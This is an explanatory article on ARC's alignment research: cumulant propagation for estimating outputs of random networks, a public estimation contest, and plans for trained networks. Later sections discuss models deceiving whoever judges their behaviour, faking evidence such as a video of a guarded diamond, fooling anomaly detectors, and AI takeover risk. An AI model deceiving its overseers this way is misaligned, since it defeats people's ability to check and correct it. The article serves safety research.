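ARC began with random objects, which have no learned structure to explain. It first solved the problem of estimating what fraction of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies on the chosen side of several random cuts, each of which divides the sphere in half. Each cut gives a point a 1 if the point is on the chosen side and a 0 otherwise, so the fraction is the average of the product of these values over the surface. ARC's method multiplies in one cut at a time and, after each step, replaces the result with the simple polynomial that fits it best. It then calculates the average of the final polynomial exactly.

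ARC used similar methods to estimate the number of solutions to a random logical puzzle and the permanent of a matrix with random entries of 1 and −1. Estimating permanents had been one of the obstacles to ARC's 2024 accuracy condition. In 2026 ARC reported having developed fairly general methods for problems that involve averages of random products.

The most important result so far is for random neural networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the simplest kind of neural network. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, then applies a simple function to each sum, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. The network has $n$ neurons in each layer and $L$ hidden layers. The weights are random, but the algorithm receives their values and has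 to estimate that network's average output when each input follows a standard bell curve.

This is easy for a single neuron. Suppose it has two inputs with weights 0.6 and 0.8. Their weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a variance of $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The average output of the ReLU is then exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.4, which can be calculated without running the neuron.

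The next layer is harder because its inputs are never negative and so no longer follow a bell curve. But each of its neurons adds up many inputs, and such sums come close to a bell curve, especially in a wide network. Cumulants can measure the remaining difference. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. Third-order and higher cumulants describe how groups of three or more quantities vary together. They are all 0 for a bell curve, so they show how far a distribution departs from one. Cumulant propagation, which Christiano and colleagues had proposed in 2022, tracks cumulants through the network.

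1. Choose the highest order of cumulant to track, $K$.
2. Start with the inputs, which have averages of 0, variances of 1, and no other cumulants.
3. At each multiplication by the weights, update the cumulants with an exact formula.
4. At each ReLU or similar function, replace the function with a polynomial that approximates it well near the current bell curve, and use this to estimate the new cumulants.
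5. At the end, return the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated average outputs.

This basic version has a flaw. The covariance of two different neurons is usually small and shrinks as the network gets wider, so the approximation in the fourth step improves. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink. Wu and colleagues therefore use a separate, more precise calculation for cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once. As their theory had predicted, the error stopped shrinking with width when they left out this correction and a related one.

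Tracking more cumulants takes more computation, since a layer with 256 neurons has about 65,000 pairs of neurons and 17 million triples. Wu and colleagues found a compact way to store the higher-order cumulants, which reduces the running time by a factor of about $n$. With this reduction, the two methods compare as follows for a mean squared error of order $\varepsilon^2$.

| Method | Running time |
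|---|---|
| Random sampling | Order $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| Best version of cumulant propagation | Order $n/\varepsilon^2$ |

For a fixed number of layers, the advantage over random sampling grows in proportion to the width. Wu and colleagues proved this for polynomial activation functions instead of ReLU, and for errors of order $1/n^2$ or less. They expect the proof to extend to other activation functions.

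Their experiments used ReLU networks. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once the algorithm tracked fourth-order cumulants. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time was smaller because the program spent most of its time on steps that account for few of the operations, though Wu and colleagues thought better code would fix this.

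The algorithm was especially good at estimating rare events. In one test, the network's output counted only if it was above a high threshold. The algorithm used about as many operations as running the network on 5,695 random inputs. Sampling that many inputs would usually miss events much rarer than one in 6,000. The algorithm's error was under 30 per cent for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, and it outperformed the other methods until the events were nearly a hundred times rarer than that. In ARC's 2024 experiment on small language models, by contrast, search had outperformed ARC's method.

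The result applies to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, so they have no goals or strategies and cannot be deceptive. Other researchers had already tracked averages and covariances through networks, and some had used them to train small ones. Wu and colleagues added an algorithm for cumulants of any order, with a proof of how its error shrinks. They also trained one small network to imitate another by reducing the algorithm's estimate of the imitation error. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent, perhaps because the guarantees no longer apply once the weights stop being random.

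### The contest

The algorithm also gets worse as networks become deeper, and ARC was confident that somebody could improve it. In May 2026, ARC launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd. Contestants had to write a program that took the weights of a random network and estimated its average outputs within a fixed number of operations. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC allowed any method, including random sampling, but said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

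In Phase 1, however, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. One team reported in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* that it had spent most of its effort on an analytic method after misreading a table of results. Plain random sampling did 4.4 times better when the team finally tested it. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods, describes an estimator that tracked only averages and covariances and had an error 340 times larger than that of sampling with the same budget. Other entrants combined the two approaches. The entry in *A variance/bias budget for deep white-box mean estimation* used sampling for the first 31 layers and formulas for the last one.

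Wu and colleagues' paper helps to explain this. They conjecture that the error of cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of the output, is at most some constant times $(L/n)^K$. For random sampling, the relative error is 1 divided by the number of runs. The table compares the two for third-order cumulants, ignoring the unknown constant. The number of runs is based on one multiplication and one addition per weight.

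| Round | Width $n$ | Layers $L$ | $(L/n)^3$ | Sampling, using the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1 in 33,000 | About 1 in 32,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1 in 512 | About 1 in 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1 in 262,000 | About 1 in 65,000 |

The network in Phase 1 was so deep for its width that ARC's approach had little chance. For Phase 2, the organisers made the network wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. They offered $100,000 in prizes, on top of the $50,000 for Phase 1. By September at least one entrant had built an estimator on ARC's third-order algorithm. Submissions were due by 17 October, and according to one participant, the winners would be announced on 15 November.

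Since the organisers chose the new shape partly to suit cumulant propagation, a win for it in Phase 2 would be weak evidence that the best methods are always mechanistic. The matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for deep, narrow networks too. Phase 1 does not refute the principle, which requires only that a good mechanistic estimator exists, and a few weeks of competition may not be enough to find one. But Phase 1 does show that ARC did not yet have one for a random network with 2 million weights. Wu and colleagues do not know whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit.

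### From random networks to trained ones

ARC plans to start from random networks and then work out how to adjust its estimates at each step of training. In Winer's account, developers would record each new piece of structure as gradient descent adds it to a network. They would turn this record into advice for an estimator, use the estimator to find the probability of a catastrophe, and train the network to reduce that probability. Winer was speaking for himself, and he acknowledged that much of this was missing.

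| What the plan needs | State of the work, according to Winer |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators for many kinds of network | Good progress for random ones |
| A way to find learned structure and turn it into advice | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real-world data | Very little concrete work, but the questions are now well defined |
| A definition of good behaviour to train towards | The most neglected part |
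| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | Mostly on the back burner |

The second item connects the results on random networks to alignment. ARC's best guess is that advice should be a shorter description of the network. For example, AlphaZero is a powerful game-playing network that learned by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules of the games, the training method and the random numbers used could reproduce its weights exactly. But that program would take as long to run as the training did, so useful advice might also include longer programs that run faster. If a description like this captured everything unusual about a network, the rest would look random, and an estimator designed for random networks might work on it. Winer wrote that good simple examples would be a huge win for this part of the plan and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

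By late 2025 ARC had begun working on simple cases of learned structure, in networks with one very wide hidden layer where training had changed only the last set of weights. Cumulant propagation can fail on these networks because it leaves out the higher-order cumulants, which training might make the most important ones. ARC had worked out what advice the estimator would need and believed the advice could be learned during training, but had not yet found an efficient way to use all of it.

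The argument for watching the training process comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power could learn anything from the code except what it outputs. If an adversary had scrambled a network's weights this way, inspecting them would be hopeless, so no method that receives only finished weights can work in every case. But someone who watched the network develop could record each piece of structure before it was hidden.

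This approach might also handle cases where the predictor knows things that no person does, which ARC's early ideas for ELK could not. Suppose a model learns that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, and nobody else knows this. If the advice records every fact as the model learns it, the estimator will also have this fact and will use it when estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Winer thought extracting all such facts from a finished model would be completely infeasible.

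Real data presents a different difficulty, because no one can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for homework help. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples. Winer justifies this by arguing that gradient descent has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while the data has not been optimised this way unless somebody has tampered with it. Developers could therefore study the world by sampling but would have to analyse the model mechanistically.

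The last two items in the table concern ELK's original problem. Even a perfect estimate of how often a model misbehaves requires a definition of misbehaviour, and a capable model might learn to satisfy the definition by deceiving whoever applies it. Winer's preferred approach is an AI system that keeps its users safe, helps them learn about the world, and leaves the hard questions to their future selves. He noted that such a system must make the world better and not merely convince the user that it has, just as a system guarding a diamond must keep it safe and not fake a video of it.

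Mechanistic anomaly detection was supposed to tell these two apart, and *Competing with sampling* relied on it to stop models from fooling the detector. Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he could not begin to explain how it would work. ARC's progress since 2025 has therefore been on estimating rare failures, while solving the problem it started with in 2021 still depends on mechanistic anomaly detection.

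### Christiano's return

Christiano had stayed involved in ARC's research and was a joint senior author of the paper on random networks. In the second half of 2026 he returned as executive director and planned to concentrate on ARC's research for the next six months. Hilton stayed as vice-president of research. Christiano continued to work one day a week at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's renamed AI safety institute. He expected ARC to grow rapidly and was hiring researchers, a chief of staff, and someone to automate as much of ARC's work as possible with language models.

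He argued that ARC could be a backup plan. He thought there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI would break down before AI became broadly superhuman. In his view, most alignment research tries to influence how models generalise, prevent malicious behaviour, or detect misalignment. All three approaches could fail at about the same time, for example if capable models always learn to do whatever training rewards, or if people can no longer recognise a harmful action even when it is pointed out to them. He thought that slowing down AI at that point would probably give researchers months or years to find an alternative, in the middle of a crisis, so they should start beforehand.

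Christiano described ARC's plan as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The result of a calculation often surprises physicists and mathematicians, but they almost always come to understand it well enough to predict it. Nobody can do this for a language model. A researcher can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves random maths problems, but cannot predict the figure from its weights. Christiano thought that language models differed only in being more complex, and that the first bet was very likely right.

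The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Gradient descent finds complicated behaviour automatically, so ARC would need a similar process that finds explanations automatically and about as easily. Mathematicians have usually managed to explain by hand the phenomena they discovered by hand, which Christiano found somewhat encouraging. But he considered this bet much riskier than the first and gave it a less than even chance of being right.

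Christiano gave ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems could do its work better. These goals include finding explanations for trained networks automatically, applying the methods to models trained on real-world data, and answering questions about behaviour that random testing cannot answer. He estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20 to 19.6 per cent. These estimates are modest, even though he founded ARC and gave them in an announcement that he also used to recruit staff. In 2021 he had put the chance of finding an alignment strategy that looks unbreakable at 25 to 50 per cent, though that was a different goal with no deadline.

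He also thought that if ARC was going to fail, there was a significant chance it would find out within 6 to 12 months, some time in 2027, because it was now pursuing a specific technical bet that could prove wrong. The first bet is unlikely to be settled that quickly, since nobody may ever be able to prove that explanations always exist. The second is more likely to give a quick answer, if ARC tries to explain small trained networks and repeatedly finds that explaining them takes far more compute than training them.
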